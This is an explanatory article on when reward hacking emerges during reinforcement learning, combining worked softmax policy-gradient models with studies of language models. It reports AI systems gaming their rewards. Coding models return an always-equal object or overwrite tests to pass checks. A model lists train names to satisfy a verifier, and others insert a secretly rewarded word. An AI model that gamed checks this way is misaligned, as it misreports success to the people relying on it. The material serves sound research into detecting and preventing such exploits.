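# When reward hacking emerges during reinforcement learning of neural networks

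## Reward hacking and how reinforcement learning changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Designers want the reward to measure success at a task, but the measure is nearly always imperfect. The network can therefore increase its reward either by getting better at the task or by exploiting flaws in the measure. Reward hacking occurs when exploits raise the reward while success at the intended task falls or does not rise with it.

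A policy is the network's probability distribution over actions or responses, given an input. For a language model, the input is a prompt, and the policy gives every possible response some probability. A rollout is one response, or one episode of a game, that the training program samples from the policy and scores. The proxy reward is the score training uses, and the true reward is the success the designers wanted it to measure.

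### Proxy reward and true reward

Designers use proxies because the true reward is often too rare or too hard to specify. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing if only success is rewarded. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game score, which also counts killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters.

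The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which OpenAI researchers used in 2016. They used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that it would track finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This behavior depended on the course layout as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon.

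The flaw can also lie in the simulator or in a human judge. In early experiments with the combat game StarCraft II, rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but when they watched the agents play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them. In another experiment, people judged from a single camera view whether a robot claw was holding an object, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object.

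For language models, the standard example is code that passes its tests without solving the problem. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The true reward was the score on a complete suite, which was not used in training. One loophole is that Python lets a program define when an object counts as equal to something else, so a response can return an object that equals everything and pass any test that compares it with the right answer. On a sorting problem, the model sorted the list at step 20 of training but returned the always-equal object at step 40.

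The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86 over the run. The true pass rate also rose at first, peaked at 0.49 near step 100, and then fell to 0.12. For about the first 100 steps, then, the two curves looked like ordinary successful training.

### What one update does

Most of the algorithms that train language models this way belong to the policy gradient family. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, boils the family down to a product of two things: the direction in parameter space that makes a sampled response more likely, and a number for how good that response was. In REINFORCE, the simplest member, the update for one rollout is:

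change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is the prompt, y is the sampled response, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which a small change to θ raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward the policy usually gets on this prompt. The advantage is r − b. A positive advantage makes y more likely, a negative one less likely, and a zero advantage leaves θ unchanged.

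If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the baseline b is zero, training pushes up the probability of every rollout that earns any reward, and the policy improves only because better rollouts get bigger pushes. This works on average, but single updates are noisy. Subtracting a good baseline removes much of the noise. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and equal pushes on every response therefore cancel out.

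The formula does not depend on how y obtained its reward, so an exploit and an honest solution to the same prompt have the same advantage if they have the same r and b.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that a language model's whole response should be treated as one action, rather than each token (a word or a piece of one), because the reward arrives only when the response is complete. They found that simple REINFORCE-style training beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the more elaborate standard method, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. PPO clips updates that would move the policy too far at once, but in their runs the clipping was active less than 5% of the time. Their rewards came from models of human preference, so some details may not carry over to rewards from test suites. Still, the results give some reason to think that a toy model with a handful of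 whole-response actions can capture much of what happens in a real run.

In a toy case, a verifier (an automatic check such as a test suite) gives a reward of 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. An honest attempt at the task succeeds four times in five, so its average reward is 0.8. An exploit is always accepted, so its reward is always 1. The payoff gap, which is the exploit's expected reward minus that of an honest attempt, is 0.2.

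### Comparing responses within a group

The formula needs a baseline, which PPO gets by training a second network to predict rewards. Group-based methods instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other.

In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets this out as a loop: sample a prompt and a group of responses, compute an advantage for each response, average the resulting gradients, take a step, and repeat. With K responses to a prompt, the advantage of response k is:

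A(k) = r(k) − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

Leaving the response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased.

If the toy policy produces six responses to one prompt, they might include four honest successes, one honest failure and one exploit. The failure receives a reward of 0 and the others receive 1. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other five, which gives 0.2 for the exploit and for each honest success, and −1 for the failure. The five honest attempts therefore have an average advantage of (4 × 0.2 − 1) / 5 = −0.04, compared with 0.2 for the exploit. The exploit has a higher average advantage only because honest attempts sometimes fail. The effect on the policy over many updates depends on how the behaviours compete for probability.

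Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the method in most of the language-model experiments above and below. It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Without the division, each of the five accepted responses would have an advantage of about 0.17 and the failure would have −0.83, which are the RLOO advantages multiplied by 5/6. The textbook shows that, apart from the division, the two methods always differ only by a constant factor, K/(K − 1), which changing the learning rate can offset. The division scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it matters mainly when groups differ in how much their rewards vary.

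In both methods, if every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, as *RePO* (2025) notes for GRPO. Prompts that are too easy or too hard tend to produce such groups. If the fifth honest attempt in the example had also succeeded, all six rewards would have been 1, and the group would not have reinforced the exploit.

### Hackable rewards and hacked runs

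Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected proxy return of a policy π, its average total reward over an episode, and J_true(π) for its expected true return. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

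J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom still ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. No choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner.

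This reassuring result does not extend to policies that choose actions at random, as neural networks usually do during training. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable. This makes the definition a poor guide to individual training runs, because almost all of them, whether they go well or badly, have a hackable reward.

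Hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", in the paper's words, and the toy case shows why. A policy that always makes honest attempts has a proxy return and a true return of 0.8, while one that always exploits has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0, so the reward is hackable. But a policy whose honest attempts succeed nine times in ten has 0.9 on both, which also improves the proxy return. Training could move from the first policy towards either of the others. The definition compares pairs of policies and makes no assumption about the path between them, or about whether a given algorithm would ever take it. It even counts pairs that nobody needs to worry about. The paper gives the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle serve its owner better by solving climate change, but is very unlikely to stumble on that while learning to wash dishes.

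Experiments support this. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout. Hacking emerged in six of their eight settings. The exceptions were bonuses for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and for a particular format in answers to health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features so rarely in those domains that it would have needed many more training steps to discover them. This explanation is plausible,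 but nobody extended the runs to test it.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that it failed to elicit hacking in coding models of 8 and 14 billion parameters directly through reinforcement learning. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and tried both single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback.

### Whether and when

So a hackable reward by itself determines very little about whether training will find and adopt the exploit, or when in the run this will happen. We also need to know which other factors determine these outcomes.

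The onset of reward hacking is the training step at which the exploit rate begins a sustained rise. Each study has to pick a threshold to identify this step, and the thresholds differ a lot. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. Beigi and colleagues use the first checkpoint at which the hack rate is at least 0.25 for two evaluations in a row. Wang and colleagues require two smoothed signals to cross their thresholds together: the average gap between the judge's score with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that show the rewarded feature. They try twelve pairs of thresholds and report the most common onset step for each run, which ranges from 68 to 478 across their six hacked runs.

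These choices matter when comparing numbers across studies. In the coding run of Beigi and colleagues, onset by their rule came at about step 164. The hack rate was still only 0.40 around step 180, so onset would have come later by the rule in *SimHack*. The true pass rate had been falling since about step 100. Between then and onset, the model increasingly wrote solutions that passed the weak tests but only partly satisfied the full ones, which the study does not count as hacks. Because onset marks when exploits become common, the true reward can start to fall some time before it.

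Even with a fixed threshold, the step at which reward hacking begins varies between training runs. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on coding problems, using two model sizes and 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. The same starting policy reached onset at very different steps under different recipes, and a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, because each run samples different rollouts and so makes different updates. Deng and colleagues therefore treat a recipe's onset as a probability distribution over steps.

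## How the gradient divides probability between honest work and an exploit

The simplest model of a training run has one prompt and a few possible responses. It leaves out nearly everything about a real network, but it has exact solutions. Even with a fixed reward, it can produce a policy that first learns to do the task honestly and then stops doing so.

### How fast each logit moves

Each response a has its own adjustable number θ(a), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

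π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ(b)) over all responses b

For this policy the gradient in the REINFORCE update takes a simple form. If the policy samples response y, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to θ(a) is 1 − π(a) when a is the sampled response, and −π(a) when it is not. Now use the policy's average reward R as the baseline, and average the update over everything the policy might sample. The −π(a) terms cancel, because advantages average to zero, which leaves

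rate of change of θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − R)

Each logit therefore moves at a rate equal to its response's probability times its advantage. The probability is a factor because a response pushes its own logit up or down only when the policy samples it. One unit of time is one update at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred updates at a learning rate of 0.01. The equation describes the average update, so it leaves out the random variation in which responses a run samples.

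### Why honest work can lead first and still lose

In 2026 Geodesic, an alignment research group, applied this equation to a policy with three actions: the toy case's honest attempt (average reward 0.8), its exploit (average reward 1), and outright failure (reward 0).

The exploit's advantage is always positive, since nothing pays more, so its logit rises throughout training. Whether it gains on honest work depends on which of the two logits rises faster. The exploit gains exactly when

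p_exploit × (1 − R) > p_honest × (0.8 − R)

At the start of training, when almost every response fails, R is close to 0 and the condition is roughly p_exploit > 0.8 × p_honest. An exploit that starts out half as likely as honest work therefore becomes even less likely relative to it at first, although the exploit has the larger advantage, because the policy samples honest work twice as often.

The condition gets easier to meet as the policy improves. The exploit's probability must be at least (0.8 − R)/(1 − R) times that of honest work. This ratio is 0.8 when R is 0, 0.67 when R is 0.4, 0.33 when R is 0.7, 0.09 when R is 0.78 and zero when R is 0.8. A policy that always works honestly earns 0.8 on average. As the policy gets closer to that, the gradient reinforces honest attempts less, until they have no advantage left, while an exploit would still have an advantage of 0.2.

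Suppose that the policy starts by failing 90% of the time, working honestly 9% of the time and exploiting 1% of the time. Solving the equations gives the following course:

| Time | Honest | Exploit | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | Nearly every response fails |
| 9 | 49% | 2% | Both behaviours grow at the expense of failures |
| 19 | 90% | 1.2% | Honest work is crowding out the exploit |
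| 470 | 99.5% | 0.3% | The exploit is at its rarest |
| 1,800 | 50% | 50% | The exploit draws level and goes on to dominate |

If the designers had stopped training at time 500, the policy would have exploited the reward less often than it did before training. Geodesic's plots have the same shape. When honest work and the exploit start out equally likely, the policy moves towards the exploit. When the exploit starts out rarer, the policy learns honest work first, then turns sharply towards the exploit if the run continues for long enough.

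This slow departure from a second-best action was known before anyone connected it with reward hacking. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studied three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the best action instead started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the policy went to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. A companion paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proves that gradient ascent through a softmax cannot avoid some sensitivity to the starting point.

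Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping, and it depends on some responses still failing. These failures keep the average reward slightly below 0.8, which gives honest work a small positive advantage. The gradient weights each advantage by the probability of the response, so honest work's advantage counts almost in full, while the exploit's much larger advantage is scaled down by its tiny probability. With the rewards used here, a policy that almost always works honestly will shift towards the exploit only once the exploit is more than twice as likely as failure, which happens at about time 470 in the worked example.

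So failures delay the point at which the exploit becomes as likely as honest work. If the policy started with the same nine-to-one ratio of honest work to exploits but never failed outright, the exploit would catch up after 33 time units instead of 1,800. The exploit's starting probability and payoff are therefore not enough to predict when this will happen.

### Where the policy ends up

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved two results about the same equation. They treat the policy as a mixture of fixed behaviours, where training changes only the mixture weights.

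Their first result is concentration: every behaviour that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its probability. The proof replaces each logit with u(a) = exp(−θ(a)), which is small for likely behaviours and large for unlikely ones. In these terms the equation becomes

rate of change of u(a) = −(r(a) − R) / Z

The behaviour's own probability no longer appears, so the difference in u between a worse behaviour and one with the highest payoff grows at a rate equal to their payoff gap divided by Z. The highest-payoff behaviour's u never rises, so if the accumulated total of 1/Z over time grows without limit, the worse behaviour's u must too, and its probability must go to zero.

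Most of the proof shows that the total of 1/Z grows without bound. Suppose the total were bounded, so that every u settled at some value. They could not all settle above zero, because the logits would then come to rest, which requires every behaviour to have the same reward. So at least one u would have to fall to zero. Under the equations, it can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t, so Z can grow at most in proportion to t. The total of 1/Z then grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t, which is unbounded, and this contradicts the assumption.

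Mei and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best action and that the shortfall in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Their bound depends on the square of the best action's lowest probability during training, so it is very weak if that action was ever rare. In the toy case, the policy is therefore guaranteed to converge to the exploit, but the theorem gives very little information about how long this takes.

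The other result, amplification, concerns behaviours that tie for the highest reward. If one of them starts out likelier than another, the ratio between them keeps increasing. Geodesic gives a short proof. For two behaviours i and j that both earn the top reward r*,

rate of change of ln(p_i / p_j) = (p_i − p_j) × (r* − R)

Both factors are positive as long as i is ahead and some worse behaviour still has probability. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability, but in this model it does. The logits always add up to the same total, and those of the worse behaviours fall without limit, so the logit of at least one highest-reward behaviour must rise without limit. The differences in u among the behaviours tied for the highest reward stay constant, so only the leader's u can reach zero.

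If honest attempts always succeeded, they would earn a reward of 1, the same as the exploit, and training would further favour whichever behaviour started out more likely, here honest work. If honest attempts earn even slightly less on average, training eventually shifts probability towards the exploit. In a run of finite length, the outcome changes gradually with the size of this gap, because a tiny gap takes a very long time to matter.

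### How long the exploit takes

The wait has a simple formula if the policy has only two actions, honest work and the exploit. Write p for the exploit's probability and g for the payoff gap. The exploit's logit rises at the rate g × p × (1 − p), and the honest logit falls at the same rate, so

rate of change of p = 2g × p² × (1 − p)²

Starting from p0, the time until the two actions are equally likely is

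T = (1 / 2g) × [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)]

With a gap of 0.2, reaching parity takes about 270 time units from p0 = 0.01 and about 2,530 from p0 = 0.001. The 1/p0 term dominates when the exploit is rare, so an exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long. The time is also inversely proportional to the gap, so with a gap of 0.001 it would be about 54,000 time units from p0 = 0.01. Going from parity to 99% exploits takes as long as going from 1% to parity, which is another 270 time units when the gap is 0.2.

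Other learning rules give very different waits. The usual comparison is with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how a population shifts towards strategies that do better than average:

rate of change of p(a) = p(a) × (r(a) − R)

The replicator equation looks almost the same as the softmax law, but its rate applies to the probability instead of the logit. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of p_exploit / p_honest rises at a constant rate equal to the payoff gap g, however rare the exploit is. An exploit that starts with probability p0 therefore becomes as likely as honest work after time ln((1 − p0)/p0)/g, or about ln(1/p0)/g if it starts out rare. With a gap of 0.2, this takes about 23 time units from p0 = 0.01 and 35 from p0 = 0.001.

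Barzdukas and colleagues note that a policy follows the replicator equation if training uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it would change the probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two behaviours that receive equal reward then stays fixed instead of growing.

The table compares the two laws for a gap of 0.2, with and without failures at the start. Each column's time scale depends on that method's learning rate, so comparisons are useful only within a column.

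| Starting probabilities | Time to parity, softmax gradient | Time to parity, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit 0.1, honest 0.9 | 33 | 11 |
| Exploit 0.01, honest 0.99 | 270 | 23 |
| Exploit 0.001, honest 0.999 | 2,530 | 35 |
| Exploit 0.01, honest 0.09, fail 0.90 | 1,800 | 11 |
| Exploit 0.001, honest 0.09, fail 0.909 | about 260,000 | 22 |

When some attempts fail, making the exploit ten times rarer lengthens the softmax wait more than a hundredfold, and halving the gap more than quadruples the wait. Failures don't change the replicator column, because under that law they cannot raise the probability of honest work relative to that of the exploit.

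Mei and Osband simulated this dependence on the gap. They used rewards of 1, 1 − g and 0, started from a policy that nearly always chose the middle action, and varied g from 0.5 down to 0.01. The time to escape grew faster than 1/g. Escape can take far longer in tasks with many successive decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of updates needed is the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look. This happens even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about typical training runs.

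*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of the extra probability factor in a small example. A learner plays matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then, a softmax learner has almost stopped playing tails, so it is slow to switch back. Adding a third action that always loses makes it adapt much more slowly, just as failures lengthen the wait in the toy case. Hennes and colleagues avoid this by skipping the softmax step when they compute the gradient, which gives a version of replicator dynamics that works with neural networks.

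Researchers usually treat the slow escape as a defect to fix. Mei and Osband's method weights each term of the update by its advantage and by how surprising the action was, which mostly suppresses the updates from rare failures. In their simulations, the escape time then grew only about in proportion to 1/g. But if the highest-reward action is an exploit, the slow escape keeps the policy doing honest work for longer, and a better optimiser could make the hacking start sooner.

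### Selection in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning selects among behaviours in a real language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open-weight model, on multiple-choice science questions labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions under the two labels were identical. Half of the example responses began "I am Alice", answered correctly on A and refused on B. The other half began "I am Bob", refused on A and answered correctly on B. After this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model used each name about half the time.

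They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. Over five random seeds, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B. Since the questions were the same under both labels, the model had not lost the ability to answer those labelled B. Training had selected the Alice behaviour, which included refusing B questions. When they trained on B questions instead, training selected the Bob behaviour. Three other models, including the much larger Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern, and accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero each time.

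Accuracy on A rose by only about half, though it should have roughly doubled if Alice became twice as common. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to their evaluation, which always took the model's most likely next token and so magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs that sampled responses normally, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

This is good evidence for concentration, but it was an easy case. Both behaviours started near 50%, and Bob got no reward on A, so the difference in reward was large. The experiment does not test what happens to an exploit that starts at 0.1% and gets slightly more reward than honest work.

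Another of their experiments comes closer to testing amplification. Here the labels were years, and the fine-tuning data mixed three behaviours that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, in shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 behaviours equally. Afterwards the 2025 behaviour had a share of 81%, which leaves at most 19% for the 2026 behaviour. The ratio between the two therefore rose from about 3 in the fine-tuning data to at least 4.3. The softmax law predicts an increase, whereas replicator dynamics would have kept the ratio fixed. I would give this result little weight, because the model's initial mixture may not have matched the data exactly and the evaluation may again have exaggerated the share of the most common behaviour.

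A second round of training, on 2026 questions, raised the 2026 behaviour to 96% despite its earlier disadvantage, because it was now the only behaviour that earned any reward.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found selection in a less artificial setting. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the input, backwards from the result, or both. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown input. During reinforcement learning on harder problems, models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Models that had learned both, and at first chose between them at random, reached at least 95%.

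The model learned to match its method to the problem. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, it reasoned forwards about 90% of the time. The three-action model cannot represent this because it has only one prompt. For reward hacking, the finding suggests that a policy could learn to exploit the reward on problems it usually fails and keep working honestly on the rest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that the model got better at the methods it already had, although this contributed less than choosing between them. In the toy case, that would mean the honest average of 0.8 can rise during training and narrow the gap.

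### Why a large network need not follow either law

Researchers who model language-model training disagree on which law to use. Geodesic uses the softmax gradient. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses GRPO with an unreliable verifier, groups responses into recurring modes of reasoning and derives a replicator-type flow. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of when a policy starts to reason about what its grader will reward, also derives an equation resembling replicator dynamics. The choice matters a great deal for rare exploits, because the wait grows with 1/p0 under the softmax gradient but only with log(1/p0) under replicator dynamics.

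Both laws assume that each behaviour has a logit of its own. In a network, the probability of a response depends on parameters that also affect every other response. If the network makes a small update on a sampled response y′, the log probability of another response y changes by approximately

α × A(y′) × [∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(y′)]

where α is the learning rate, A(y′) is the advantage of the sampled response, and the bracket measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. In the softmax model, the probabilities alone fix this overlap. In a network it depends on what the two responses have in common, so an exploit can become more or less likely before the policy has ever sampled it.

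The optimiser also affects how quickly probability shifts. Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weak but steady gradient towards a rare behaviour can therefore have more effect than it would under plain gradient descent, and the wait for that behaviour may grow more slowly than 1/p0.

The exploit's probability also varies from prompt to prompt. An average of 0.001 might mean 0.001 on every prompt, or 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others. If each prompt had its own logits and the policy never failed outright, the exploit would need 2,530 time units of training on a given prompt to become as likely as honest work in the first case. In the second case, it would need 33 on the prompts where it occurs. In a network, the exploit might then spread to other prompts.

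Self-trapping seems to occur in neural networks too. Mei and Osband trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, they taught it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it with ordinary policy gradient for 10,000 steps, repeating the experiment 100 times for each length of pretraining. The longer the pretraining, the more errors remained at the end. This agrees with the toy model's prediction that a higher-reward action takes longer to recover when it is rare, although Mei and Osband did not measure whether the recovery time follows 1/p0.

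Geodesic also cautions that the exact paths depend on the softmax parameterisation and that its simulations do not prove that the same effects occur in language models. I think the direction of the argument is more reliable than any of the waiting times. A policy can improve honestly for a long time while a higher-reward exploit remains available, and nothing in the gradient guarantees that this will last.

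## When the exploit pays more: task difficulty and verifier errors

The three-action model gave every honest attempt the same average reward of 0.8. In a real training set, the policy can solve some tasks easily and others not at all, so the benefit of exploiting the reward differs from prompt to prompt. This benefit also depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong responses and whether the policy can learn to produce those responses.

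### The payoff gap on a single prompt

Write s(x) for the average reward of honest attempts at prompt x. If an exploit always earns 1, its payoff gap on that prompt is

g(x) = 1 − s(x)

The gap is zero on a task the model always solves and 1 on a task it never solves. An exploit that works only a fraction a of the time has a gap of a − s(x), so honest work earns more reward wherever s(x) > a. Penalties for detected exploits also shrink the gap.

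Very different training sets can have the same average. If s is 0.8 on every prompt, the gap is 0.2 everywhere, and the policy with the highest reward exploits every prompt. If s is instead 1 on four fifths of the prompts and 0 on the rest, the average gap is still 0.2, but all of it comes from the hard fifth. A policy that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt gains nothing by exploiting the easy ones. If it exploits only the hard ones, its proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 1 while its true reward stays at 0.8.

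An evaluation of the true reward would show no decline in this case, but the policy would not learn to solve the hard prompts. Once it exploits them every time, all its responses to them earn 1, so their advantages are all zero and training no longer reinforces progress on those tasks.

A policy that cannot distinguish the prompts has the same exploit probability on all of them. Because the average gap is 0.2, this probability follows the same course as in the uniform case. The policy ends up exploiting even the tasks it could already solve, and its true reward falls to 0.

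The split also makes the model learn the exploit faster on the hard prompts. If there are only two actions and the exploit starts at a probability of 1%, it becomes as likely as honest work after about 54 time units, compared with 270 when the gap is 0.2 everywhere. On the easy prompts, both actions get a reward of 1, so their probabilities don't change.

Difficulty in this sense depends on the current policy. If the model can learn a task, s(x) rises during training and the gap closes, unless the model starts using the exploit on most attempts first. It then samples too few honest attempts to learn the task, and the gap remains.

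### Exploits on harder tasks

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit that works at every level of difficulty. Each task describes a set of trains, labels each one eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the answer gives the listed trains the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still passes, while a list of names fails.

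They tested a range of models on tasks at 20 levels of complexity. The models produced 40 such lists on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano produced 331 of those 458, so its results show the pattern most clearly. The last column below gives the failure rate among answers that were not lists, as an estimate of the payoff gap.

| Levels | Solved with a real rule | Passed with a list | Estimated payoff gap |
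|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 99% | 0% | 0.01 |
| 6–10 | 74% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 11–15 | 12% | 59% | 0.71 |
| 16–20 | 3% | 74% | 0.89 |

The estimate is rough because the model may have used lists on the tasks where honest work was least likely to succeed. Still, the model used lists more often when the gap was larger, as we would expect if it exploits the tasks it cannot solve.

Results from other models show that a large gap alone does not lead a model to use the exploit. OLMo-3 32B also solved only 2% of the hardest tasks, but it never used a list. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13 lists. GPT-5 mini solved more of the hard tasks honestly when it reasoned for longer, which should have narrowed the gap, but the number of lists it used rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Longer reasoning may have made it better at finding the exploit.

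These tests measure finished models. To see whether the verifier causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming check. With the ordinary verifier as the reward, the scores with and without renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the difference stayed near zero. This is good causal evidence, although it rests on one run of each kind. True performance levelled off but did not collapse, as expected from the split training set, but Helff and colleagues did not break the training curves down by difficulty.

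In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. An easier mix of training problems reduced reward hacking overall, both with and without a monitor.

Two evaluations also found more hacking on harder tasks, though neither involved training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with planted exploits available throughout. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each level. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) kept the exploits the same but lengthened the honest solution, from a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants to 23 on the hard ones. None of the 13 models exploited the hard variants less often than the standard ones.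 The increases were mostly small for models that rarely cheated, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0% to 1.8%.

### When the exploit adds to the task score

So far the exploit has replaced honest work. Some exploits can be combined with it, and then a solved task offers no protection. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments of this kind by an AI company. Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to write short texts under constraints such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". They also secretly rewarded the word "silver":

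reward = (1 − w) × task score + w × (1 if the response contains "silver", otherwise 0)

Adding the word to an honest response raises its reward by w at every level of difficulty, because the increase doesn't depend on whether the response satisfies the constraints.

The researchers varied the task score and recorded when half the responses contained the word.

| Task score | Its course in training | Steps until half the responses contain "silver" |
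|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread most slowly when the task was moderately difficult and the model could still improve at it. It spread fastest when the model had almost no chance of satisfying the constraints, because using the word was then the main way to increase its reward. In another run, the researchers banned words containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". This made hacking easier, which they attribute to the ban capping the task score.

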